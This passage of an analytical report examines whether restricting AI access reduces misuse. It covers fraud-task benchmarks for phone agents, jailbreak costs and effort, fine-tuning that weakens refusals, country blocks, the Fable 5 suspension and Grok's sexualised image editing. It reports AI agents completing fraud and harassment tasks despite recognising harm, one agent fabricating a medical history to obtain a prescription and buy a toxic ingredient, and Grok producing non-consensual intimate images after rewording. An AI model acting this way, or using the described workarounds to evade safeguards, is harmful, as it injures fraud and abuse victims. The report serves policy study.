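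| Model operating the phone | Tasks completed | Tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 78% | 0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% |

A human reviewer had to approve every action in the phone tests. When an agent was about to do something harmful, such as send an abusive comment, the reviewer stopped it but counted the action towards completing the task. The results therefore measure what the agents would have done, without the harm to victims. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to write a prescription, and ordered and paid for an ingredient of a highly toxic substance.

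Some of the low refusal rates reflect how the researchers defined misuse. They counted anything that broke their chosen regulations, including posts that discourage marriage or flaunt wealth, which many developers would not try to block. But this doesn't explain the results on fraud. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 1.4% of fraud tasks at the first step, compared with 7.2% of harassment tasks. Fraud may be harder to spot because it often consists of ordinary actions, such as sending a message or posting contact details, and a fraudulent invoice can look much like a genuine payment reminder.

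Sun and colleagues also found that agents often recognised harm and went ahead anyway. GUI-Owl identified 68.8% of the misuse when asked to judge whether instructions were harmful, but it never refused misuse instructions given to it as tasks. A company that tested only whether its model could recognise fraud would therefore learn little about whether the model would commit it.

GPT-5.4 refused most of these tasks, but AutoGLM-Phone completed 48 of the same 50. GUI-Owl ran on a single consumer graphics card and averaged 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person. For simple fraud on a phone, a user whose request is refused by one commercial model might therefore lose very little by switching to another model.

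### Closing the fine-tuning route

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* notes that fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals. Closing a fine-tuning service could therefore remove one way around a restriction. OpenAI's decision to end new training jobs on its own service in January 2027 may have this effect, but the company gave customers practical reasons for it. In an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, it told developers that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting them is "cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses now require fine-tuning.

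OpenAI has also been retiring some models that customers had already fine-tuned. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Fine-tuned versions of newer models can last longer.

Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune two other providers' models, Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. Developers of open-weight models can't stop users from fine-tuning them, but they can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, assessed this approach in open-weight protein models in October 2026. It found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

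### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Safeguards on the best-protected models have become harder to defeat. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, summarises findings from two years of testing. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system in some way.

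The institute's tests in 2026 suggest that experts can still break some leading models in several hours. Its researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's performance on hacking tests intact, so a successful attacker could get nearly the full benefit of the model. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar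 ones.

The effort required also varies greatly between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding one that worked in every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

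Differences in method and timing may explain why the results for GPT-5.6 seem to conflict. The UK institute's experts tested versions of the model before launch, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they reported. FAR.AI tested it later, using combinations of known techniques and assuming a low-effort attacker. For some models, FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. An estimate of the effort needed to bypass safeguards therefore depends on the kind of attacker as well as the model. Automation could also reduce the hours of human work needed. In February 2026, the UK institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

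Protection is uneven even within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Companies have concentrated on the dangers they consider most severe. Fraud often gets less protection, and Anthropic lists it as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a long jailbreak time for bioweapons about how soon Victor could get his invoices written.

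Raising the effort required should deter people less the more they expect to gain. Someone who asks for a fraudulent invoice out of curiosity may give up after one refusal. Victor, who steals $1,000 a month, would recover a cost of $58 in about two days and a cost of $14,000 in 14 months. This is only an illustration, because FAR.AI's figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices.

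One person's effort can also serve many others. If 100 fraudsters split the cost of a jailbreak that took $14,000 to find, each would pay $140, and if someone published it, the rest would pay nothing. FAR.AI found that some of the components of its successful attacks could be located on public forums in about fifteen minutes. But sharing a jailbreak widely may also shorten the time it works, because the developer can block the technique after learning of it. OpenAI also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, which adds an obstacle for determined users.

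FAR.AI expects attackers who meet a refusal to try several other models before giving up. It didn't observe this in its tests, but attackers have a reason to switch because some models cost less to break than others. A would-be hacker refused by Fable 5 would spend much less breaking Grok 4.5 than persisting with Fable 5, even if Grok's help was worse.

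## Natural experiments: country blocks and the sudden loss of a model

Safeguard tests show whether a workaround exists, but measuring how many people use one requires observing users who have lost access. Researchers can do this when a government or company suddenly cuts off some people but not others. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event, not the researcher, determines who loses access.

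Researchers have studied three cases: Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI's long-standing exclusion of countries such as China, and the US order that took Claude Fable 5 out of service in June 2026. These studies covered programmers and scientists, nearly all of them presumably doing legitimate work. The results are therefore some evidence of how often people use workarounds or switch models (w and d in the earlier formula), but very little evidence about harm.

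### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the company that sells the email assistant blocks it in Italy, and reports of fake invoices there fall from 100 a month to 70. In France, where the assistant still works, reports fall from 100 to 90 over the same period, perhaps because banks have improved their checks. Reports in Italy would probably have fallen by 10 even without the block, so the estimated effect of the block is 20 fewer reports a month, not 30.

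The method assumes that the two countries would have changed in the same way without the block. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the countries followed similar trends before the block. If they have records on individuals, they can also compare each person before and after the block, so that lasting differences in skill or diligence between people don't distort the result.

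Synthetic control helps when an event affects a single country and no other country is a good match for it. Researchers combine several unaffected countries into one artificial comparison. If a blend of 60% France and 40% Spain had closely followed the Italian figures for months before the block, the gap between Italy and the blend afterwards would be the estimated effect.

Either method can mislead if something else happens to only one of the groups at the same time.

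### Italy's block of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT because, it said, OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI disabled the chatbot for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. During the block, people in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through another country. Programmers also still had access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology.

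The first study appeared within three weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. The main measure was releases, finished versions of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed an employer or another organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days after the block, roughly half the usual chance of about 2.4%. There was no significant difference over the next three business days.

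Kreitmeir and Raschky also used synthetic control to look for workarounds, comparing Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Italian Google search interest in VPNs rose by 52 points on a relative scale, which does not measure the share of all searches. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges rose by about 9% over the week. Tor is free software that hides where a user is connecting from, and bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder to recognise and block. The number of people using Tor's publicly listed entry points hardly changed. The paper's interpretation is that programmers lost two days setting up workarounds and then carried on as before.

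The evidence that the block reduced output is weak. The paper's main comparison contains 16 estimates of the block's effect, covering four measures, two groups of users and two periods. Only the fall in releases was statistically significant. With 16 estimates, about one would be expected to be significant by chance even if the block had no effect.

A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis with one of more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant effect on overall output, although Italian users resolved fewer reported problems in their projects. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do some productive work in the first two business days. The paper's possible explanations are that ChatGPT often produced faulty code at the time, which beginners could not recognise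 as faulty, or that it distracted them. Given these results, the earlier figure of 50% is not a sound estimate of the block's effect on Italian programmers' output.

The 2024 paper still includes the evidence of workarounds, but only in an appendix, and calls it tentative. Searches for VPNs show interest rather than use, and the figures cover everyone online in Italy, so they don't show what share of ChatGPT's users got around the block. The paper also notes that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so some people may have had a workaround at home but not at work.

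*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period, tracking 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. It counted the projects each person started and the code changes they saved or proposed, and matched Italians with French and Portuguese users who had similar records. Italian users' output fell by 6.4% over the four weeks of the block, and by 8.7% in the first week alone. Their output returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was back.

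The newest quarter of users lost the most, about 15%, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners improved. The two studies define beginners differently and measure different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did. Someone who worked on just as many days but saved fewer changes would look unaffected by the first measure and less productive by the second. That doesn't explain why beginners would improve, so the effect on them remains unsettled. For programmers as a whole, a modest fall seems the most credible estimate because it comes from a longer period and a larger sample.

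The researchers counted people who kept their access through a VPN as blocked, which complicates these estimates. If 20% of users had done this, a 6.4% fall overall would mean an 8% fall among those who lost access. Bonabi and colleagues reported the first week separately for this reason, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN so soon. But the search data suggest that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, so some people probably used workarounds in the first week too. The difference between 6.4% and 8.7% is also within the margin of error.

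The block does seem to have had some effect. If everyone who relied on ChatGPT had quickly reached it through a VPN, their output should have recovered within days, but the weekly estimates show no steady recovery. Output was about 8% lower in the first week, 3% and 1% lower in the next two, and 7% lower in the fourth. These estimates are noisy, and only the first is clearly different from zero.

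Italians had few other chatbots to move to. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's EU launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. If those dates are right, Italians would have had to disguise their location to use either one, as with ChatGPT.

Copilot was the obvious legal substitute, at least for people willing to pay for it. Bonabi and colleagues therefore compared projects written in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They concluded that few people had switched because the difference was not statistically significant, although it was in the direction one would expect if some had. A similar block today would probably cause far more displacement, because users have many more models to choose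 from.

### Scientists in countries that OpenAI excludes

Italy's block ended after four weeks, but OpenAI has kept ChatGPT out of China, Russia, Iran and several other countries since its launch in November 2022. Users needed an IP address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account for the early versions. The Chinese government also restricts access to ChatGPT. If these barriers worked, scientists in the excluded countries should have used ChatGPT much less than scientists elsewhere.

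In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They couldn't observe who used the chatbot, so they inferred it from vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT overused some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others.

The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed. They then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions by their words. The classifier averages four standard statistical models' estimates of the probability that ChatGPT was used on an abstract. If the average was above 50%, the abstract counted as ChatGPT-assisted. The classifier beat two commercial detectors, both on abstracts not used in training and on a set that included 70 papers whose authors had declared their use of AI.

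It also wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. These errors don't explain the main result. They were about equally common in permitted and excluded countries in biology and medicine, and rarer in excluded countries in a second collection, which covers fields such as computing, mathematics and physics.

By August 2023, about 12.6% of all the preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use, including 22.3% of those from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access. Use was "7.7% higher" in the excluded countries according to the paper's summary, which doesn't specify whether the difference is relative or in percentage points.

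The 7.7% gap in ChatGPT use between excluded and permitted countries is almost certainly in percentage points. China produced more than 80% of the preprints from excluded countries, and its rate of use was 22.3%. Even if nobody in the other excluded countries had used ChatGPT, the group's rate would be about 18%, nearly 7 points above the permitted countries' 11.1%. A relative difference of 7.7% would put the group at only about 12%. The paper's statistical models, which adjust for subject and month, give gaps of 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in the other collection. A gap of 7.7 points means that use was roughly 70% higher in the excluded countries.

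There was no significant gap between the two groups through early February 2023, while ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot. Other models spread after that, and workarounds may have too. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major chatbot that was legal in China, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023. The gap had appeared by then, so Ernie Bot can't have started it, but it could have contributed later, because the data run until March 2024. In that case, some apparent workarounds would be displacement to a Chinese model.

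Chinese scientists may also have had more use for a tool that improves their English, because they usually publish in a foreign language. Their use of ChatGPT could therefore be high and still be much lower than it would have been without the restriction. To address this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. They again found no significant difference in the first two months, but after that, use was about 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was prohibited.

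This makes it less likely that the restriction prevented much use, but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI excluded these countries from the start, so unlike Italy, they have no earlier period of free access to compare with. Scientists in China and South Korea may also differ in how much they want help with writing, for example because of pressure to publish abroad. If 30% of Chinese preprints would have involved ChatGPT under free access, then 22% would still be a reduction of about a quarter. The paper's conclusion that geographical restriction "has proven ineffective" in science is therefore too strong, though the evidence does show that a great deal of use continued despite the restriction.

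Scientists may also find restrictions easier to get around than most people do, since they can polish an abstract in a few minutes on a borrowed account. A fraudster like Victor needs dependable access every day, and losing an account in the middle of a fraud would set him back more.

### Buying a way in

Bao and colleagues describe a market that appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch to serve people without legal access. Sellers offered approved accounts, as well as phone numbers and internet addresses in permitted countries. Others ran proxy servers, which pass a customer's requests to ChatGPT and return the answers. In July 2024, OpenAI took further steps to block users in excluded countries after it kept detecting API traffic from China.

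The trade has continued through services like the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues examined. These services let people get around a regional limit without technical skill, as long as they can pay. A restriction that depends on most people not knowing how to use a VPN will therefore weaken as these services become easier to find.

Resellers also make it harder for the developer to see who is using its model. A proxy service with 1,000 customers can look like one busy customer, or like a few dozen ordinary ones if it spreads the traffic over that many accounts. Closing an account interrupts the service for everyone using it, but the reseller can move them all to another account without their having to do anything. Defences that look for suspicious patterns in one person's requests over time also work badly when many people's requests are mixed together.

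Access of this kind could affect people who never use it. A company can send a model a huge number of questions, collect the answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. US AI companies have accused Chinese developers of using distillation to help build open-weight models, and China has denied the accusation.

If the accusation is right, regional blocks have leaked in a way that would not show up in a count of evaders. A few customers with bulk access could transfer some of a closed model's abilities to a model that anyone can download. That would make the destination more useful to every displaced user, including a fraudster in a permitted country whom the original developer had banned. In the formula, h_d would rise even if few people used workarounds.

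Similar abilities are poor evidence of copying because developers who work separately can arrive at similar results. Account records that tied bulk requests to a particular company would be stronger evidence, but they wouldn't show how much the company's model had gained from the answers.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The US order of 12 June 2026, which followed a reported jailbreak, restricted access by nationality rather than by country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, both inside and outside the United States.

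The order would have required cutting off a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. An internet address gives a rough location but does not show nationality. Anthropic later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone. All its other models stayed available.

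The rule covered only some users, but the company could not tell them apart from the rest, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the episode, concluded that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether they should have controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but they would also give foreign users a reason to borrow or buy an American's account.

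The suspension came from outside and ended 19 days later, so researchers could compare what the same people did with and without the model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used public GitHub records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can label work with the name of the model that helped. Hua found 297 developers who had submitted at least one pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) naming Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model that remained available, and never Fable 5.

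| Work by the 297 developers | Fable 5 available (9–12 June) | Suspension (15–30 June) | After its return (2–15 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-labelled pull requests that named Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| All pull requests that carried a Claude label | 16.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the Claude-labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8. The few that still named Fable 5 may have contained code from before the suspension.

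The switch made little difference to how much work the developers finished. Hua measured the share of pull requests that were merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days. Using difference-in-differences, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Developers with access used Fable 5 for only some pull requests, and the estimated gain for each of those was 2.7 points, which was also not statistically significant. The developers also didn't slow down during the suspension, opening an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after the suspension.

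The effect was smaller than Fable 5's lead of about 11 points over Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test, might suggest. Hua attributes this mainly to developers mostly giving AI tools tasks that the older model could already do. The measure also leaves little room for improvement, because more than 90% of the developers' pull requests were merged in every period. In a sample of about 2,000, developers had themselves approved 95% for merging. A merge shows that the developer considered the work finished, but not how good the code was or how long it took to write.

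### What the labels can't show about rivals

The 74.6% figure is a share of the pull requests with a Claude label, not an estimate of how many people stayed with Anthropic. A developer who had moved to OpenAI's or Google's coding tool would no longer produce these pull requests, so the most loyal customers are the easiest to observe.

Of the 253 developers who opened any pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one with a Claude label. The other 169 might have written code by hand, used Claude without the label or switched to a rival, but Hua could not distinguish between these. Labelled work made up 6.7% of everything the group submitted, so the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 were only about 5% of the total. Rivals were an option. In July, Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Cheaper, open and intelligent* that Chinese models were gaining popularity in the United States.

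The fall in labelled work from 16.5% to 6.7% can be explained by how Hua selected the developers. All of them had submitted labelled work during Fable 5's first three days, so the share in those days was bound to be high. It had also been 6.7% before the release. The data cannot show whether many developers moved to rivals or almost none did.

The slow return to Fable 5 is also hard to interpret. The fall from 82.3% to 26.9% could mean that a short suspension changes habits for longer than it lasts, but other factors could have contributed. Under Anthropic's new terms, subscribers on most plans could use Fable 5 for only up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and needed usage credits after that. A new model, Sonnet 5, came out on 30 June, and the US holiday of 4 July fell in the same period. Anthropic's stricter safety classifier may also have put some people off.

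One developer also distorts the figure. About a third of the labelled pull requests after the return mentioned Claude without naming a model, and 82% of these came from one person who used a custom label. Excluding that person's unnamed pull requests would raise Fable 5's share from 26.9% to about 37%. This is still less than half of its share in June, but the first three days after a launch, when people are trying out a new model, are a poor guide to normal use.

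### Blocking users or withdrawing the model

The country blocks left the model running and tried to keep certain people from using it. Anyone who appeared to be in a permitted place could still get an answer, so a VPN, a bought account or a proxy was enough. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it stopped serving the model entirely, so neither a VPN nor a reseller could provide access. This works only if the developer holds the only copies of the weights. Hua's data show no sign that people found a way back to Fable 5, though 19 days is a short test. Most of the observable work moved to Anthropic's next-best model.

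Closing workarounds doesn't necessarily reduce harm, since their users may move to another model. Suppose a country block leaves 40 of 100 fraudsters using a VPN, while 30 move to another model and 30 give up. If the company withdraws the model instead, and the 40 VPN users also move, 70 fraudsters will be using the other model. If each fraudster does one unit of harm with the original model and half a unit with the other, withdrawal reduces the remaining harm from 55 units to 35. If the other model is just as useful for fraud, 70 units remain under either approach. In general, when everyone who would have used a workaround moves, closing it reduces harm by w·(h_w − h_d), where w is the number of people who move, h_w is the harm each would have done through the workaround, and h_d is the harm each does with the other model.

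Hua's results suggest that honest programmers lost little by falling back on Opus 4.8. But if Opus 4.8 was nearly as good for everyday programming, it may have been nearly as good for everyday fraud, so withdrawing the stronger model may have prevented little of it. The difference between the models would matter most for tasks that only the stronger one can do, such as finding deeply hidden software flaws, and accepted pull requests provide almost no evidence about those. Users who fell back on Opus 4.8 at least stayed where Anthropic could monitor them.

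A withdrawal can be partly reversed before the problem is solved. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Checking a short list of organisations is much easier than checking the nationality of millions of people in real time, though the approved accounts then become a target for attackers.

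## A feature closed in one place and open in others: Grok's image editing

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it closed every channel at once. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI restricted image editing with its chatbot Grok in only some channels, after users had made millions of sexualised images with it, many from photos of real people.

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users can mention the account in a reply to anyone's post, and Grok answers in the same thread. They can also use Grok privately, inside X or through a separate app and website. Since August 2025 the website had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content, including full nudity.

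In December 2025, xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images. Anyone on X could now reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered photo in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that one public request replaced the four steps previously needed to make and spread such an image: finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the picture in private and publishing it somewhere else.

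### How many images Grok made

Requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

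From a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of more than 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. The five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

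These figures don't measure how many people Grok sexualised against their will. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (Belanger, 2026) cautions that the Center's total may be inflated. The Center counted any image of a person in revealing clothing, including swimwear, so it could have included a woman who asked Grok to brighten her own beach photo. But much of the use was plainly abusive. *Grok’d*, from the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), reports that more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone.

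Users didn't need a jailbreak for any of this, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from the European research group AI Forensics. Their requests were worded so repetitively that a filter could have stopped much of the abuse with little effect on other users. X's first restriction instead limited who could use the feature.

### The restrictions, channel by channel

On 9 January, people who asked Grok for images in public replies began getting a message that they needed a paid subscription. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still made pictures for free. Within hours, according to Tech Brew, people had also found that any X user could select an image and click "Edit image". On a phone, a long press on the image opened the same feature.

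X announced further measures on 14 January. It would stop the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, and would keep the account's other image features for paying users only. TechSpot reports that X also promised to geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal. The block would apply to all users in those places, through both the public account and Grok inside X. The United Kingdom was one of the places covered.

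| Channel | After 9 January | After the announcement of 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public replies on X | Paying users only | Paying users only, with edits of real people into revealing clothing blocked for everyone |
| Edit button on X | Open to free users | Still open to free users on 15 January, though the geoblock was meant to limit it in some countries |
| Grok's own app and website | Open | Still open for sexual content in private |

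The new blocks had gaps even where they applied. The Washington Times (2026) found free users editing images through the button the day after the announcement. In the UK, reporters from The Verge could still use free accounts to digitally undress real women in photos, often just by rewording the request. Conger and colleagues observed that the public account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

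### The fall on the public account

AI Forensics comes closest to a before-and-after measurement because it looked for the same thing both times. Between 25 December and 1 January, about half of the images it sampled from Grok's account showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, fewer than 10% did.

The second sample came too early for X's new clothing block to have had much effect, so the paywall or some unannounced change must explain most of the drop. A paywall restricts who can make requests without changing which images the model will generate, so AI Forensics infers that X had already added some safeguards, although paying users may also have requested different kinds of images.

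The total number of images fell too. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all afterwards. If they carried on at the same rate and nobody subscribed to regain access, the total would have fallen by 78%. With the share showing minimal attire also down from half to a tenth, there would have been about 96% fewer such images. This is only a rough illustration of how large the effect on the public account may have been.

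Some of this fall may have had other causes, which can't be ruled out without a comparison group. The surge began with a joke by Musk and might have faded as people lost interest. Governments were also opening investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. Still, Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, and because the fall was so fast, the restrictions probably caused much of it.

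### Reuters' tests of the chatbot

Grok's chatbot behaved differently from its public account. Nine reporters in the US and the UK tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. They uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They also made up stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

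Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters report at length. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, the difference between the two rounds could easily be due to chance, and the companies did not say whether they had changed anything in between.

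Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times. Other failures included error messages, no response and pictures of a different person, so some may have been technical faults. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their tests don't show how Grok would have handled such requests.

The reporters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused all of them. A casual user who lost access to Grok could not have typed the same request into one of these rivals and got the same picture. For such users, this weakens the objection that restrictions are pointless because others offer the same thing, although people willing to look could still find dedicated undressing sites.

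### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology conducted the largest study of the public account after the restrictions. X had declined to give them official access to data, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's replies page at random times each day and saved the latest exchanges. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

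An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which, apparently, a user explicitly asked for a non-consensual intimate image and Grok complied. A researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the photo and may have consented. Excluding these conversations lowers the share to 2.94%. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, mostly at a few percent of each day's image conversations, with one peak slightly above 6%.

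Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a request for swimwear. Far more users asked for more revealing clothes in general (60.4%) or for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit (54.1%), and many requests combined several changes. Some asked for transparent fabric or supplied a second photo showing a costume for Grok to copy. The block on bikinis would produce this pattern if it pushed users towards other requests, but the pattern might also have existed before the block.

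The study's data begin five weeks after X's announcement of 14 January, so Fontana and colleagues had no baseline and could not determine whether abuse had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The earlier estimates are a poor substitute because they count different things.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
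| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Images of people in sexual positions, revealing clothing or sexualised fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Image conversations in which a user explicitly requested a non-consensual intimate image and Grok complied | About 3% |

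The Center's figure and the Delft one are based on different definitions, so they don't show that the rate of abuse fell from 65% to 3%. A picture of an invented woman in a bikini would count towards the Center's figure but not the Delft one. Many of the January images would probably not have counted under the Delft test, but nobody knows how many.

We can roughly compare volumes instead. Conger and colleagues' estimate of 1.8 million images comes to about 200,000 a day. The Delft researchers found about 41 cases a day among some 55,000 sampled conversations. At that rate, Grok would have needed roughly 270 million public conversations a day to produce 200,000 cases. That is hardly plausible, given the estimate of 83.5 million users a month in late 2025 that Vergnolle (2026) cites in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Even if only a quarter of the January images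 met the Delft definition, Grok would have needed about 67 million public conversations a day.

This assumes that the sample was representative and that each conversation produced one image. Even so, public abuse probably fell a lot. NBC News reported in April that the number of sexualised deepfakes Grok made and posted on X appeared to have decreased significantly, though users were still getting past the restrictions.

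### Does it help if the images are private?

On one reading, the restrictions worked where the harm was greatest. When Grok answered in public, the image appeared in the victim's own thread, where friends, colleagues and strangers could see it. A person who generates an image in private has to take another step to publish it, and some won't bother. In the earlier formula, the harm per user after a workaround (h_w) may therefore be well below the original harm (h).

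xAI may instead have moved the abuse out of sight. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it depicted politicians or people who appeared to be minors. The pictures and videos from Grok's image service were far more explicit than those on the public account. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

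Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, argues that the harm lies in creating the image without consent and that distribution multiplies it. If so, a private image is still harmful, though less so than a public one. Both readings can then be partly right, and how far each is right depends on how many people moved and what they did with the images.

Suppose 100 people each used the public account to make one abusive image a week, and each image did one unit of harm. After the restriction, 60 stop and 40 turn to the private app. Ten of the 40 post their images by hand and do as much harm as before. The other 30 keep theirs private, and each of those images does 0.3 units of harm. Total harm falls from 100 units a week to 19. If the app's more explicit output doubled the harm of every image, the total would still be only 38.

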